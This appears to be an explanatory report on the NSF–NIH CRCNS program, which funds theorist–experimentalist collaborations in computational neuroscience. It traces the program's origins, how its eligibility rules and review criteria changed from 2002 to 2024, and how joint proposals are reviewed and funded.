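# Funding programs that required theorists and experimentalists to work together in neuroscience

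## Why neuroscience funders wanted theorists and experimentalists to apply together

Collaborative Research in Computational Neuroscience (CRCNS) is a grant program that two US government agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), opened to applicants in the winter of 2001–02. It funds research on how nervous systems process information. Unusually, it required each project to cross disciplines, typically by pairing a scientist who builds mathematical models of the nervous system with one who takes measurements from it. Other public and private funders have set similar conditions for larger teams. These funders believe that the two kinds of scientist achieve more when they work together, and suspect that the ordinary grant system keeps them apart.

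### Theorists, experimentalists and one successful prediction

Experimentalists in neuroscience take measurements, most often recordings of electrical activity in animals or people. Theorists build models, which are equations or computer simulations that reproduce what a cell or circuit does and, at best, predict something nobody has yet looked for. Other researchers write the statistics and software that turn recordings into results, and CRCNS accepted their work too.

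At the first meeting of grantees in NSF's Collaborative Research in Computational Neuroscience (CRCNS) program, participants in a session on international collaboration thought that American students specialize in biology or mathematics too early. By the time these students do research, they often find the other field's way of thinking almost impossible to follow. The group gave this as one reason to look for partners abroad, according to a summary by Geoffrey Goodhill of the University of Queensland in the meeting's report, *Collaborative Research in Computational Neuroscience (CRCNS) 2005 Principal Investigators’ Meeting*.

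Wilfrid Rall, a biophysicist who joined a small mathematical group at NIH in 1957, is a good example of what can happen when someone crosses between theory and experiment. A neuron receives signals through branching fibers called dendrites and sends signals out along another fiber, its axon. The axon usually meets a dendrite or the cell body of the next neuron at a junction called a synapse. Rall worked out the mathematics of how current spreads through dendrites. In 1963 and 1964 he applied it to recordings that Gordon Shepherd had made at Oxford from the rabbit's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals about smell.

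In Shepherd's experiment, an electric shock made a whole layer of the bulb's output neurons, the mitral cells, fire at once, while an electrode recorded the voltage at a series of depths. Rall recounts in an autobiographical essay that he and Shepherd spent much of those two years tuning a punch-card simulation to match the recordings. Simulated mitral cells reproduced the first two phases of the signal but not the third, in which current flowed from deep in the bulb to a layer nearer the surface. The mitral cells had only axons at that depth, and their resistance was far too high to carry the current. Only the granule cells, a second and very large population, had dendrites that spanned the whole distance. The simulation fitted the data if the granule cells were excited in the outer layer, but not if they were excited deep down. The outer layer had no branches of mitral axons to excite them,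 but it did have mitral dendrites, tangled with those of the granule cells. The model therefore suggested an unconventional connection, a synapse from one dendrite to another.

Such dendrodendritic synapses exist. John Rinzel, who had worked with Rall, cited the prediction in April 2000 at a workshop of the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), the NIH's neurology institute. But the workshop's technical report (NINDS, 2000) called models designed to be confirmed or refuted "surprisingly rare", because experimenters often lacked the techniques to test even simple theoretical results. Many models instead described data compactly or suggested why a system might work as it does, which is less obviously useful to an experimentalist.

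Rall's career also shows how badly theorists and experimentalists could get on. In 1957 he pointed out that several laboratories had misjudged a basic electrical property of motor neurons because they had interpreted their recordings as if the cells had no dendrites. One of those laboratories belonged to John Eccles, a leading physiologist. By Rall's account, when he submitted the full theory to a journal in 1958, a hostile referee persuaded the editors to reject it, and he recognized Eccles from the notes in the margins. The rejection didn't affect Rall's job, since he was on the NIH's own staff and his chief gave him complete freedom in his research. But a theorist at a university generally needs a grant, and grant referees decide whether the work happens at all.

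### How an application reaches its judges

A funder that wants a certain kind of research issues a solicitation, a document describing what it will pay for, who may apply and how it will judge proposals. The principal investigator (PI) is the scientist who leads a project and answers for the money, and a co-PI shares that role. The two agencies handle proposals differently after receiving them.

NIH is a group of institutes, most of them responsible for a set of diseases or a part of the body. Applications normally go to a study section, a standing panel of scientists that scores everything submitted in its area. An advisory council then gives a second opinion, and the institute decides what to fund. NSF covers science and engineering generally and is divided into directorates by discipline. According to NSF's 2001 description of its procedure, a program officer picks at least three outside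 experts to review each proposal by mail, in a panel or both. The officer weighs their advice and recommends a decision to a superior. An NSF officer can therefore choose reviewers to suit an unusual proposal, while an NIH applicant usually faces a panel with settled habits. At both agencies, applicants first have to find a unit whose mission their proposal serves.

Proposals that were half mathematics and half physiology had trouble getting funded. At the 2005 meeting, a grantee recalled sending similar work to NIH, where a reviewer called the computational and theoretical aims tangential to the project. Engineers would have thought such a proposal risky. NSF reported that the chair of another session feared that engineering programs would treat computational neuroscience as medicine, while the biomedical community would find it too theoretical, and neither would fund it. These objections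 were not all prejudice, since NIH exists to improve health and has real difficulty funding proposals with no visible medical use.

This testimony deserves somewhat less weight because it comes from people who held CRCNS grants and wanted the program to continue. They also disagreed about which agency treated theorists worse. Some thought NIH had been more generous to researchers who study the mathematics of changing systems, while others said NSF had supported more of them for longer. The grantees had no proper statistics on this and asked for some.

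The complaint predates the program. NSF's *Synergistic Neuroscience and Mathematics/Physics/Engineering Approaches for Understanding Information Processing* (1996) reported on a workshop that brought physicists, mathematicians and engineers together with neuroscientists. The organizers wrote that biologists had plenty of data and the others had plenty of methods, but that the existing way of funding research did too little to bring them together. They wanted a "new culture" of collaboration between theoreticians and experimentalists, and one practical reason they gave was that new instruments could record as many as 10,000 signals, which nobody had adequate tools to analyze.

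### The workshop of April 2000

Four years later, NIH took up the same question at a NINDS workshop on 28 April 2000 in Rockville, Maryland. The workshop grew out of a wider NIH effort to reach computer scientists. The listed participants were thirteen scientists from universities and research laboratories, four NIH officials, including the director of NINDS, and one NSF official. The stated purposes were to teach NIH staff why theoretical neuroscience matters, particularly what modeling can do that experiment cannot; to identify what was holding the field back; and to recommend what NIH should do about it. The participants were already convinced that the field mattered, and several worked in the kind of partnership that the agencies would soon require. David Tank and Sebastian Seung presented joint experiments and models of how a goldfish holds its eyes still, and Stephen Lisberger described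 a model, made with the theorist Terrence Sejnowski, that predicted where in the brain an eye reflex is learned.

Charles Wilson, a neuroscientist at the University of Texas at San Antonio, gave the most concrete account of what kept modelers from getting NIH money. He explained that a good computational proposal had to respect the culture of study sections by stating precisely what the applicant would do over the life of the grant and why. Reviewers mostly rejected "fishing expeditions", meaning proposals that only set out to find values for large numbers of parameters. Participants added that physicists often failed because they had not learned how to write an NIH application, and that NIH had traditionally not funded engineering or abstract neural networks. They also wanted more respect for research on simple animals such as lobsters and slugs, which are easier to model than monkeys.

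NINDS recorded a suggestion to coach the physicists. *Computational and Theoretical Neuroscience* (Pyle, 2000), the general report of the same meeting, recorded a recommendation to change the review process so that reviewers could judge theoretical proposals more accurately. Requiring collaboration makes more sense if the problem lies with the applicants than if it lies with the reviewers. An experimentalist with a record of NIH grants can tell a physicist what a study section expects, but adding an experimentalist to the application does not put a mathematician on the review panel.

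The participants also debated whether NIH should fund pure modeling, with no experimental collaborator, but did not settle the question. Some said they had seen very insightful purely theoretical studies. The technical report contains another argument for funding such work: an algorithm can be worth understanding for its own sake, whatever machine or tissue runs it, and some abstract algorithms had already shaped how people think about the brain. NINDS did not record the case against, but a possible reason appears in Pyle's report. The participants clearly agreed that NIH should put more money into theory, but they thought undirected money would do less good, and they judged collaborations between experimental and theoretical scientists the most likely to be "immediately profitable".

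That claim is only about where extra money would pay off soonest, and it leaves open whether a theorist working alone might produce more in the long run. It also seems to conflict with the technical report, in which many participants warned that people from different intellectual cultures need time to learn from one another and that funders should not expect quick results. Both could be true if the claim referred to existing partnerships and the warning to new ones. A program that requires collaboration will attract both kinds of partnership.

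Most of the closing recommendations in the technical report concerned people and universities. The participants wanted NIH to help create more training centers like the privately funded ones for physicists and engineers entering neuroscience, and to support graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. They suggested paying for sabbaticals in which professors could design new courses or learn another field, and for a program that would take a scientist through a few years of research in an unfamiliar discipline and then into a faculty post in a department that wanted to change. They also wanted universities to tell each other candidly what had worked and what had failed. They did not settle whether to overhaul the undergraduate biology curriculum. Pyle explained that careers got so much attention because postdoctoral pay in biology was low enough to put off engineers and computer scientists,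 and biology departments offered theorists few permanent jobs. A project grant lasting a few years addresses these problems only indirectly.

### The launch of the joint program

Yuan Liu of NINDS and Dennis Glanzman of the NIH's mental health institute organized the workshop, and NSF (2001) named both among the program officers in the first CRCNS solicitation. The NSF official at the workshop, Ruzena Bajcsy, came from the computing directorate, which would receive the program's proposals. It seems likely that the meeting contributed directly to the program, along with the older concern at NSF, although neither account of the workshop contains a proposal for a joint program with NSF.

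In the solicitation, the agencies wrote that knowledge of genes, molecules and patterns of neural activity had grown dramatically, but understanding of the computational principles behind them had not kept up. They thought it made sense to cooperate because the subject spanned computing, engineering and basic biology, which NSF already supported, and biomedical research, which NIH supported. They also held that projects that cross academic boundaries are often more productive and creative. They presented this as the program's driving principle but cited no study to support it.

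The records disagree about when all this began. In NINDS's *Joint NSF/NIH Initiative to Support Collaborative Research in Computational Neuroscience (CRCNS)* (2001), a web listing of the NIH notice, the release date is 5 March 2001. That is almost certainly a clerical error. The listing already cites the solicitation by its number, NSF 02-018, and a text copy of that solicitation bears the date 7 November 2001. NSF confirmed the month in the follow-up solicitation, NSF's *Collaborative Research in Computational Neuroscience (CRCNS)*, and NIH (2001) dated its own copy of the notice 6 December 2001. The sequence is therefore:

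| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 November 2001 | NSF issues the first solicitation |
| 6 December 2001 | NIH publishes its notice of the program |
| 14 December 2001 | Letters of intent due |
| 4 February 2002 | Full proposals due |

Scientists who first learned of the program from the NIH notice had eight days to send a letter of intent and about two months to write a proposal. This schedule favored pairs who already knew each other, and the agencies said they wanted to encourage existing collaborations as well as new ones. Four NSF directorates and seven NIH institutes together offered about $7 million for the first competition. The workshop had left open whether modelers could get funding for projects with no tie to another discipline, and the agencies decided that they could not, at least for this money. NSF later called the response to the first solicitation "overwhelming".

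## What the NSF–NIH program required of applicants

In the first CRCNS solicitation, for applications in February 2002, NIH and NSF required "interdisciplinary collaborations" and warned that they would return other applications without review. They expected theorists and experimentalists to apply together, but they also allowed a lone scientist with the right mix of skills to apply. Over the next 22 years, NSF and its partners rewrote the rule several times. They excluded lone applicants and gradually stopped specifying which kinds of scientist they wanted. The program always required work across disciplines, but it never strictly required both a theorist and an experimentalist.

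### The rule of 2002

Applicants could demonstrate collaboration by naming a co-investigator whose credentials and academic post were in a different area from the PI's, "or by other means". The agencies gave a computer scientist and a neurobiologist as a typical pair. They also accepted "a single investigator with appropriate multidisciplinary expertise". Since a few scientists can do both modeling and measurement, this exception makes more sense if the aim is to combine the two in one project than if it is to get two research communities to talk to each other.

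The agencies said they would return applications that were not clearly "collaborative and/or interdisciplinary". This wording could be read to allow a collaboration between two mathematicians from the same department, but the agencies presumably didn't intend that, because they also told applicants to describe the interdisciplinary work they would do.

The agencies then listed four things they expected of the projects:

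1. Applications would include collaborations between computational or modeling experts and neuroscientists.
2. The collaborators would develop and refine their models over what might be a long period, with intense interaction between modelers and experimentalists.
3. They would go on interacting as new experimental results arrived and as the models began to shape later experiments.
4. The development and testing of models would provide a framework for designing experiments and would generate new hypotheses about the healthy and the diseased nervous system.

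Reviewers could check only the first of these when the application arrived, by reading the investigators' names, posts and publication records. For repeated refinement, they could check whether the plan left time for several rounds of modeling and measurement, but the investigators might not follow the plan. Sustained interaction could not be observed until the project was under way. For models that shape experiments, reviewers could see whether the proposal named an experiment whose design depended on a model's output, but not whether the experimentalist would run it if that output made the experiment inconvenient.

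The last three expectations describe integration well, in which a result from one side changes what the other side does next. At the application stage, however, the agencies could only check whether a proposal included people who might do this. They phrased all four as expectations, with no penalty for an applicant who fell short.

The research also had to relate to biological processes and "optimally" provide hypotheses that biologists could test. This ties theory to experiment differently, because a theorist can meet the condition without a partner by making a prediction precise enough for someone else to check.

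### How the rule changed

For the 2004 competition, NSF removed the exception for single investigators. Proposals now had to be clearly innovative, collaborative *and* interdisciplinary, so a researcher with broad training could no longer qualify alone. NSF warned that proposals without these qualities would not be competitive and "may be returned without review", whereas the agencies had earlier said that such proposals would be returned. NSF also described the program as a way to encourage new collaborations, whereas in 2002 the agencies had wanted to encourage new and existing ones, but the entry rule treated both alike.

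At the same time, NSF cut the four expectations to three, dropping the one about sustained interaction. It also changed who was supposed to interact, from modelers and experimentalists in 2002 to "scientists and engineers from different disciplines" in 2004. This second change was the first sign that NSF was starting to see the pairing of theorist and experimentalist as one option among several.

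In the 2008 call, NSF still required collaboration but removed the warning about returned proposals from the passage on collaboration. It adopted stricter wording about participants, writing that proposals "should include" modeling experts, theorists and experimental neuroscientists. It also strengthened the wording about content, writing that computational research "should lead to" testable hypotheses. And it began to require a two-page coordination plan describing how the collaborators would work together.

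In 2008, NSF still warned that it would return proposals, but for faults an administrator could find by counting. For example, a scientist could not be PI or co-PI on more than one research proposal in the same round. This limit probably matters more in a program that requires collaboration, since an experimentalist with attractive data could otherwise join several theorists' proposals at once. In the 2014 call, NSF raised the limit to two proposals of any kind.

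In 2011, NSF first stated that the program "does not prescribe any particular mix" of backgrounds or approaches. It also stopped suggesting that applicants name a co-PI with a post in another area, and instead asked for investigators with complementary experience and training. But it still expected modelers, theorists and experimentalists to work together on each project. An applicant without an experimentalist would have found the first statement encouraging until reading this expectation a few lines later. NSF repeated both statements in 2014 and, for the last time, in the call for October 2015.

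In 2016, NSF removed most of this tension by changing its wording. It now expected collaborators to combine expertise in "computation or modeling, theory, and/or experimental neuroscience", so a team with no experimentalist could meet the program's stated expectations.

NSF gave no reason for the change, but in the same call it added comparing large-scale experimental data with models to its list of suitable topics. Two people with different computational skills can do such work on recordings that someone else has already made. NSF probably wanted to admit such projects, though the only evidence is that it made both changes at once.

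NSF added the minimum number of investigators last. In the call for the January 2018 deadline, it required "scientific collaborations" without saying how many people had to take part. NIH soon announced a replacement for that call, and by 2020 NSF was asking for "two or more investigators". NSF gave that number in the cover sheet instructions, while explaining that collaborators didn't need to come from different organizations, so it was probably clarifying what reviewers already assumed and not setting a new policy.

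In the latest call, for competitions from 2024 on, NSF kept the minimum of two but deleted the numbered expectations and the model pair of a computer scientist and a neurobiologist, which it had used since 2002. NSF still requires collaboration but does not prescribe a combination of disciplines. It asks applicants to decide which expertise the project needs and to make a convincing case for it. It also dropped the sentence that asked for testable hypotheses, although projects must still fit the mission of one of the funders. Applicants have much more freedom under this version, but reviewers have a harder job because they must judge whether a team has the right combination of people without a standard pair for comparison.

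### Three applicants under three rules

Three hypothetical applications show how much these edits could matter. In the first, a physicist who builds models and records from neurons applies alone. In the second, a theorist applies with an experimentalist who runs a recording laboratory. In the third, two theorists, a mathematician and a computer scientist, plan to model recordings that other laboratories have made public.

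| Applicants | 2002 | 2004 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist who also records, alone | Eligible | Almost certainly ineligible | Ineligible |
| Theorist and experimentalist | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible |
| Two theorists using public data | Probably eligible, but short of one expectation | Probably eligible, but short of one expectation | Eligible |

The agencies wrote the 2002 exception for people like the physicist. In 2004 an applicant could still have pointed to the words "or by other means", which NSF had left in place, but it is hard to see how a project with one scientist could be clearly collaborative. Under the 2024 rule the physicist needs a second investigator, who could be a statistician from the same building if the proposal made a convincing case that the project needed one. The risk is that some applicants will recruit a colleague mainly to satisfy the rule.

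The theorist and the experimentalist would have qualified every time. They would also have met the first expectation in 2002 and 2004, and with a sensible plan they could have promised to meet the others. Meeting these requirements did not guarantee that they would influence each other. The theorist might have spent four years modeling data that the laboratory had collected for its own purposes, while the experimentalist carried on as before.

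The two theorists are the hardest case to judge. They come from different fields, so they meet the requirement to cross disciplines even under the 2002 rules. But neither is a neuroscientist, and in 2002 and 2004 the agencies expected one. They attached no penalty to that expectation, so a program officer would probably have sent the proposal out for review, where the reviewers could have marked it down. Under the 2024 rules the pair meets every requirement if they can show that their skills complement each other and that they will work closely together. Two mathematicians with similar training would struggle in all three years.

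In 2002 the agencies cared mainly about whether a project included different disciplines, and one person could supply them all. By 2024 NSF required at least two people and left the choice of disciplines to them. Of the three applicants, the later rules exclude only the physicist, who may well be doing the most integrated work because he or she can go from a model to a new recording without having to persuade anyone else. The two theorists are better placed than they were in 2002, even though they will never record from a neuron.

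A CRCNS award did not necessarily go to a partnership between theorists and experimentalists, particularly after 2016, so anyone who wants to know how such partnerships fared has to look at who was on each grant.

### Size, partners and present status

Of the $7.0 million on offer in the first competition, $3.0 million was to come from NSF and $4.0 million from NIH. By 2004 more of their units had joined. NIH counted five NSF directorates and nine NIH institutes, up from four and seven, but the expected budget was only about $5.0 million a year. Later calls were more ambitious:

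| Call | Money expected per year | Awards expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $7.0 million | 20–25 |
| 2008 | $5 million | 10–15 |
| 2011 | $5–20 million | 15–25 |
| 2020 | $5–20 million | 20–25 |
| 2024 | $5–30 million | 20–30 |

NSF's budget forecasts for 2002 and 2024 probably don't measure the same thing, so the apparent growth of as much as fourfold may be misleading. The 2002 forecast was $7 million for 20 to 25 awards, or $280,000 to $350,000 each, which fits the cost of a single year. The 2024 forecast was $20–30 million for 20 to 30 awards, or very roughly $1 million each. That is far more than a typical CRCNS project costs in a year, and about what a larger one costs in total. The number of awards is a safer guide to the program's growth, and it has hardly changed. All of these forecasts were subject to the availability of funds.

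Individual awards have always been modest. In 2002 the agencies expected to pay $100,000 to $500,000 a year for three to five years. In 2004 NIH capped its awards at $250,000 a year in direct costs, which cover the research itself but not university buildings and administration. NSF capped its awards at $500,000 in total costs. Since 2008 the usual range for all funders has been about $100,000 to $250,000 a year in direct costs. NIH's cap has stayed at $250,000 for two decades, so inflation has greatly reduced its value.

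Two laboratories that split the largest typical award evenly get $125,000 a year each. That might support a postdoctoral researcher and some running costs, but it would not pay for a new recording laboratory. The program therefore suits an experimentalist who already has equipment and other grants. In international projects the same money has to cover more, because the typical range is for the work in all countries combined.

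The German research ministry became a formal member of the program in 2011. NSF had previously invited German–American projects separately. The French National Research Agency (ANR) and the United States–Israel Binational Science Foundation joined in the 2014 call. A year later, NSF opened the program to projects that linked the United States with two or more other countries. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology joined for the January 2018 deadline, and Spain joined later that year. ANR's *Launching of an international call for proposals in Computational Neuroscience* (2018) lists two Spanish agencies among the funders, but only one remained by 2024. The US Department of Energy joined in 2020 and pays up to $400,000 a year in total costs for up to three years.

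Each foreign agency pays for the scientists in its own country, so an American experimentalist can work with a theorist in Germany or Israel without paying the theorist from an American grant.

NSF set three annual deadlines in the 2024 call, the last on 12 November 2025. A week earlier, Reiriz Martinez (2025) reminded members of the Bernstein Network, an association of computational neuroscientists, that they could still apply (*Deadline for Collaborative Research in Computational Neuroscience proposals next week*). The agencies from Germany, France, Israel, Japan and Spain were still taking part.

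In August 2026 NSF listed CRCNS as waiting for a new solicitation and was not accepting proposals. It had not announced the program's end or given a date for the next call. There seems to have been an earlier gap of more than two years. The last letters of intent under the 2004 call were due on 1 December 2005, and the first deadline of the next call was in February 2008.

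## How joint proposals were planned, reviewed and paid for

When NSF reopened CRCNS in 2008, it began requiring applicants to write a coordination plan explaining how the partners would work together. It also began giving reviewers a separate set of questions about the collaboration. Both were still in place in the 2024 call.

An invented project can illustrate what each stage of the process can detect. A theorist at one university and an experimentalist at another want to know how a mouse judges that ten seconds have passed. The theorist has two models. In one, neurons fire in a fixed order. In the other, the activity of a group of neurons climbs slowly to a threshold. The experimentalist can record from the neurons and briefly silence them with light, and the models predict different errors after the neurons are silenced. The pair ask for $200,000 a year in direct costs for four years.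 They might work together, or they might be a nominal partnership, in which two laboratories share a grant but otherwise work separately.

### The coordination plan

NSF introduced all four parts of the plan at once, in the 2008 call:

1. the specific roles of the PI, co-PIs, other senior staff and paid consultants;
2. how the investigators will manage the project across institutions and disciplines;
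3. the specific means of bringing the science together, such as workshops, student exchanges, meetings at conferences or shared software repositories;
4. the budget lines that pay for those means.

The wording has hardly changed since, except for international projects. In 2011 NSF told German–American teams to describe exchanges of students and researchers, including the timing, length and logistics of visits. By 2024 it asked the same of every project seeking money from several countries.

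Applicants get up to two extra pages for the plan, on top of 15 for the rest of the project description, so they don't have to cut any science to fit it in. They also have to put most of the evidence about the partnership in the plan, because the 2024 rules restrict what collaborators can say in their letters. Each letter must follow a set sentence, describe the promised work or resources in 20 words or fewer, and not praise the project.

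The mouse project could come with either of these plans:

| Part | Weak plan | Strong plan |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The theorist leads the modeling and the experimentalist leads the recordings. | The theorist proposes when to silence the neurons, and the experimentalist can veto a time that is impractical. A postdoctoral researcher works in both laboratories. |
| Management | The investigators make decisions together and talk every month. | In month 12 the investigators compare the first results with both models and choose between two experiments described in the proposal. |
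| Means of working together | A shared folder, an annual conference and student visits "as appropriate". | The experimentalist sends recordings within two weeks of each session. The postdoctoral researcher spends six weeks a year with the theorist. |
| Budget | A general travel line. | Separate lines for the shared salary and for $9,000 a year in visits. |

Both plans cover all four parts, so an administrator checking for completeness would have to accept both. Under the weak plan, the experimentalist could finish four years of recordings without looking at a model. An outsider reviewing the strong plan's progress after a year could find out whether the models had affected the choice of experiment.

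The strong plan also has a risk: a second experiment that depends on the first can look like indecision to NIH reviewers, who wanted precise plans, as Charles Wilson had warned in 2000. Applicants can reduce the problem by describing both possible experiments in advance, but this takes up space and requires more preparation.

The budget lines are probably the most informative part, because money spent on visits can't be spent on animals or salaries. But the $9,000 for visits is only 4.5 percent of this project's annual direct costs, and two laboratories that wanted the grant badly enough would readily promise it.

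A partnership in name only could therefore submit the strong plan and ignore it. NSF treats the proposal, including the plan, as part of the award. But it relies on its standard annual report, which covers accomplishments, participants and publications, and the CRCNS calls do not ask investigators to report separately on whether they followed their plan. NSF's specific warnings about returning a project description without review concern excess length and missing information about earlier grants. They don't mention a thin plan, so reviewers have to identify one themselves.

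### Eight questions about the collaboration

For its first six years, the program required collaboration but gave reviewers no criterion for judging it. Under the criteria that NIH and NSF published for 2002, reviewers were to consider the training of "the investigator", in the singular. The closest criterion to collaboration was whether the experiments use special features of the scientific environment "or employ useful collaborative arrangements". NSF kept that wording in 2004.

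In 2008 NSF added a criterion called "Quality of collaboration". It contained six questions, which NSF offered as suggestions that might not all apply to a given proposal. In 2011 NSF added a seventh, about students and early-career researchers. A 2012 letter from NSF inviting French–American projects referred to the "quality and value" of the international collaboration, and in 2014 NSF renamed the main criterion "Quality and value of collaboration". By 2024 NSF had split one question in two and was presenting all eight as factors to be considered:

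| Question, in short | What it tests | How a nominal partnership could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Is the expertise complementary and suited to the problem? | Complementary skills only | Name a good modeler and a good physiologist |
| Does the project productively bring together new combinations of investigators? | Mainly novelty | Choose a partner for the application |
| Does the collaboration make new approaches or resources possible? | Integration, in part | Promise software that one side writes for the other |
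| Are the roles clear? | Division of labor | Divide the project into two separate halves |
| Is the coordination efficient and effective? | Integration, if reviewers look for decisions that depend on both sides | Schedule plenty of meetings |
| Will several disciplines advance? | Benefit to both fields | Publish separate papers in each |
| Will the project produce useful resources for others? | Value to outsiders | Release the data |
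| Will students and early-career researchers get unique collaborative experience? | Integration, if a trainee works on both sides | Send a student on a short visit |

None of these questions is directly about whether one partner's result would change what the other does next. A reviewer can raise that under coordination, or under new approaches, where the mouse project would do well because neither scientist alone could choose between the two models. But a reviewer could also answer all eight questions by considering only whether the team has the right skills.

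The question about roles may even favor proposals that keep theory and experiment separate. A project in which the theorist helps design experiments and the experimentalist objects to the model's assumptions is harder to describe clearly than one in which the theorist only models and the experimentalist only records. It is also more likely to produce disagreements about who decides. NSF has good reason to want clear roles, since vague ones often mean that nobody has thought about the work, but clear roles are poor evidence that the two sides will work closely together.

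NSF probably asks about new combinations to find projects for which the grant makes a difference, since two scientists who have worked together for years might continue without it. But those two also have the best evidence that they can influence each other. In 2008 NSF asked about new combinations of "investigators, approaches, or resources", so an established pair with a new method could answer yes. The 2024 version has a separate question about investigators, and the same pair can get credit for the method only under the next question. NSF published no weights for the eight factors, so it is hard to know how much being an established pair hurts a proposal.

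For international projects, NSF also asks reviewers to consider mutual benefits and "true intellectual collaboration" with the foreign partner. This comes closer to testing integration than most of the general questions do, and it would make just as much sense for projects within the United States.

Besides the collaboration criterion, reviewers apply NSF's two general criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and NIH's questions about significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. A proposal with excellent science and a mediocre partnership could still do well.

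### One panel for all the funders

The proposal for the mouse project goes to NSF, whichever agency ends up funding it. As usual at NSF, program officers choose outside experts in the fields it covers to review it. The first two calls required at least three reviewers, and later calls mention three to ten. In its 2015 call, NSF described this as a joint panel review process used by all participating funders.

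In the 2002 competition, NIH and NSF required a letter of intent with a description of up to 500 words. They used the letters, which they didn't judge, to start choosing panelists before the proposals arrived. For 2004, NSF cut the description to 250 words and let applicants suggest reviewers. It dropped the letters in 2008, but applicants could still name reviewers they wanted or wanted to avoid.

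Joint panels matter because specialists tend to see the other field's half of a joint proposal as a distraction. One NIH reviewer, for example, called a grantee's computational aims tangential. A panel of physiologists might like a project's mouse recordings but question paying for a theorist, while a panel of mathematicians might find the models too simple to be interesting and the animal work expensive. Either panel could reject the project for reasons that make sense within its own field. On a panel with both kinds of expert, a physiologist who doubts the value of the models at least has to argue with someone who understands them.

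Mixed panels can also leave nobody responsible for judging the connection between the experiments and the models. Through 2008, NSF told reviewers to address only the considerations they were qualified to judge. This was sensible advice, but a physiologist might then grade only the recordings and a mathematician only the models. Two excellent laboratories with separate projects would do very well under that division. The calls also do not guarantee that every proposal will have both a theorist and an experimentalist among its reviewers, although the officers' duty to find experts in the relevant fields should usually produce both.

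The panel's judgement is advisory. In 2002 the NIH and NSF officers planned to meet twice. At the first meeting, after the applications came in, they would find out which units were interested in which projects. At the second, after the review, they would agree on a list by consensus. They could consider relevance to the program and breadth of impact as well as the panel's recommendations.

Since 2008, applicants have also been unable to submit the same project to the joint panel and an ordinary study section at the same time. NSF warned that it would return duplicates without review. The mouse pair therefore have to decide before applying which kind of panel is more likely to understand their proposal.

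### Who pays for the project

If the panel likes the mouse project, NIH and NSF decide which of them will fund it. They reserved that decision from the start, "at the option of the agencies, not the applicant". NSF might pay because the project advances the theory of neural computation, or an NIH institute might because a faulty sense of time is relevant to a disease it studies.

If NSF takes the project, its usual procedure follows. NSF aims to tell applicants within six months whether it has recommended their proposal.

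If an NIH institute is interested, the path is longer:

1. NIH invites the investigators to resubmit the proposal in its own format.
2. They may not change the scientific content or ask for a larger budget.
3. NIH enters the application in its system and presents the results of the joint review to the institute's advisory council.
4. The institute makes the final decision.

The joint panel replaces the study section, so no second panel of specialists can cut the theory or the experiments from a proposal. The schedule could be tight. In 2004, proposals were due at NSF on 30 January and the chosen applications had to reach NIH by 24 March, which left under eight weeks for review, selection and resubmission.

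The ban on changes protects the project that the panel approved. The experimentalist can't win the competition with a theorist on the team and then cut the theorist's work from the NIH version. But the investigators also can't use the resubmission to fix scientific weaknesses that the reviewers found. NSF did note in 2024 that NIH institutes may ask applicants to spread the budget differently across the years, as long as the total does not rise.

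Since 2008, NIH has expected applicants to use its option to name more than one principal investigator, at first when the applicants worked at different institutions and later wherever appropriate. This gives the theorist formal standing in the project, but it doesn't guarantee that the experimentalist will take the theorist's advice.

Shared selection partly solves the old problem of finding a funding unit whose mission fits the project, because investigators no longer have to guess whether their work is medicine or engineering before anyone reviews it. But at least one funder must still choose to pay for the project, however well it scores. Some NIH institutes are specific about what they want. In the 2024 call, the biomedical imaging institute referred developers of image-analysis methods to another of its programs if their computation was not directly linked to testing or generating a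 neuroscience hypothesis.

A partnership in name only could easily pass this stage. The funders check relevance, budgets and formats, and the CRCNS rules set no minimum share of the budget for either partner. Most of the money could go to one laboratory while the other received enough for a student and some travel. A reviewer might object to the imbalance, but it can be reasonable, since experiments usually cost more than models.

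International projects had an additional difficulty because one country could approve its half while another turned its half down. Ken Whang, the NSF program director who coordinated CRCNS for many years, described the funders' solution in *Mechanisms for International Collaboration*, an undated slide presentation from about 2013. The funders would share the review and keep "coordinated but autonomous funding decisions". By then, more than 20 percent of proposals were international.

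The partners use this autonomy differently. Germany's ministry invites successful applicants to submit a second, formal application. The French agency makes its own selection after considering the panel's recommendation and consulting the other funders. NSF explained in 2014 that the US–Israel foundation reviews projects with Israeli investigators that NSF or NIH has already chosen, and usually funds them if it has enough money. This arrangement carries the least risk for a joint team, but the foundation gives up most of its influence over which projects it supports.

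### The annual meeting

In the 2004 call, NSF told applicants to budget for the PI's travel to an annual meeting of CRCNS investigators, probably near Washington. This instruction was not in the 2002 call, but NSF kept it in calls after 2004.

NSF funded one of these meetings to promote discussion and collaboration between experimental and computational neuroscientists, according to the award abstract on Grantome, an online database of grants. The investigators were also to report on their projects and discuss the program itself.

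The 2025 meeting took place over two days in November. The host, UC San Diego, invited program officers and researchers without CRCNS grants as well as the funded investigators, and particularly encouraged grantees and their trainees to present posters on their progress. NSF awarded $49,999 for the event, according to its award record, *Conference*, and each project also pays for its own PI's travel. The final deadline under the current call had passed the day before the meeting, so anyone who found a partner there was too late to apply under that call.

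The meeting is a weak check on whether partners are working together. The budget rule covers travel for "the PI", so one member of a pair could go alone and present one half of the work. In the mouse project, the experimentalist could show a poster mostly about the recordings and mention the models only in the last panel. A program officer might ask what the theorist had contributed, but the calls specify no consequence for an unsatisfactory answer. The meeting probably does more for scientists who already want to collaborate, because they can see how other pairs work and meet possible partners for a later project.

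### What happens when the grant ends

The funders gave much less thought to a partnership's second grant than to its first. The 2002 and 2004 calls contained no instructions about renewal. In 2008 NSF wrote that projects funded by NIH would be expected to seek renewal through "competing continuing applications", which meant competing again for another period of support. In 2014 NSF stated explicitly that these applications should go directly to NIH "rather than as proposals to the CRCNS program". The same rule applied in 2024.

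An NIH renewal would normally go to a study section, so four years after a mixed panel approved the mouse project, a specialist panel could decide whether it continued. The theorist might again look like an unnecessary expense. Because the investigators would know this in advance, they could make the renewal more conventional, for example by expanding the recordings and reducing the modeling to a final aim. Finding out how often this happened would require the investigators' own accounts.

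There are reasonable arguments for sending renewals to ordinary NIH programs. CRCNS was small, and successful pairs who kept returning could eventually have taken up much of its budget. Ordinary programs have far more money, and a partnership that can win funding there no longer needs special treatment. But this works only if four years of good results change how a study section sees joint work, and the complaints that led to CRCNS were partly about study sections.

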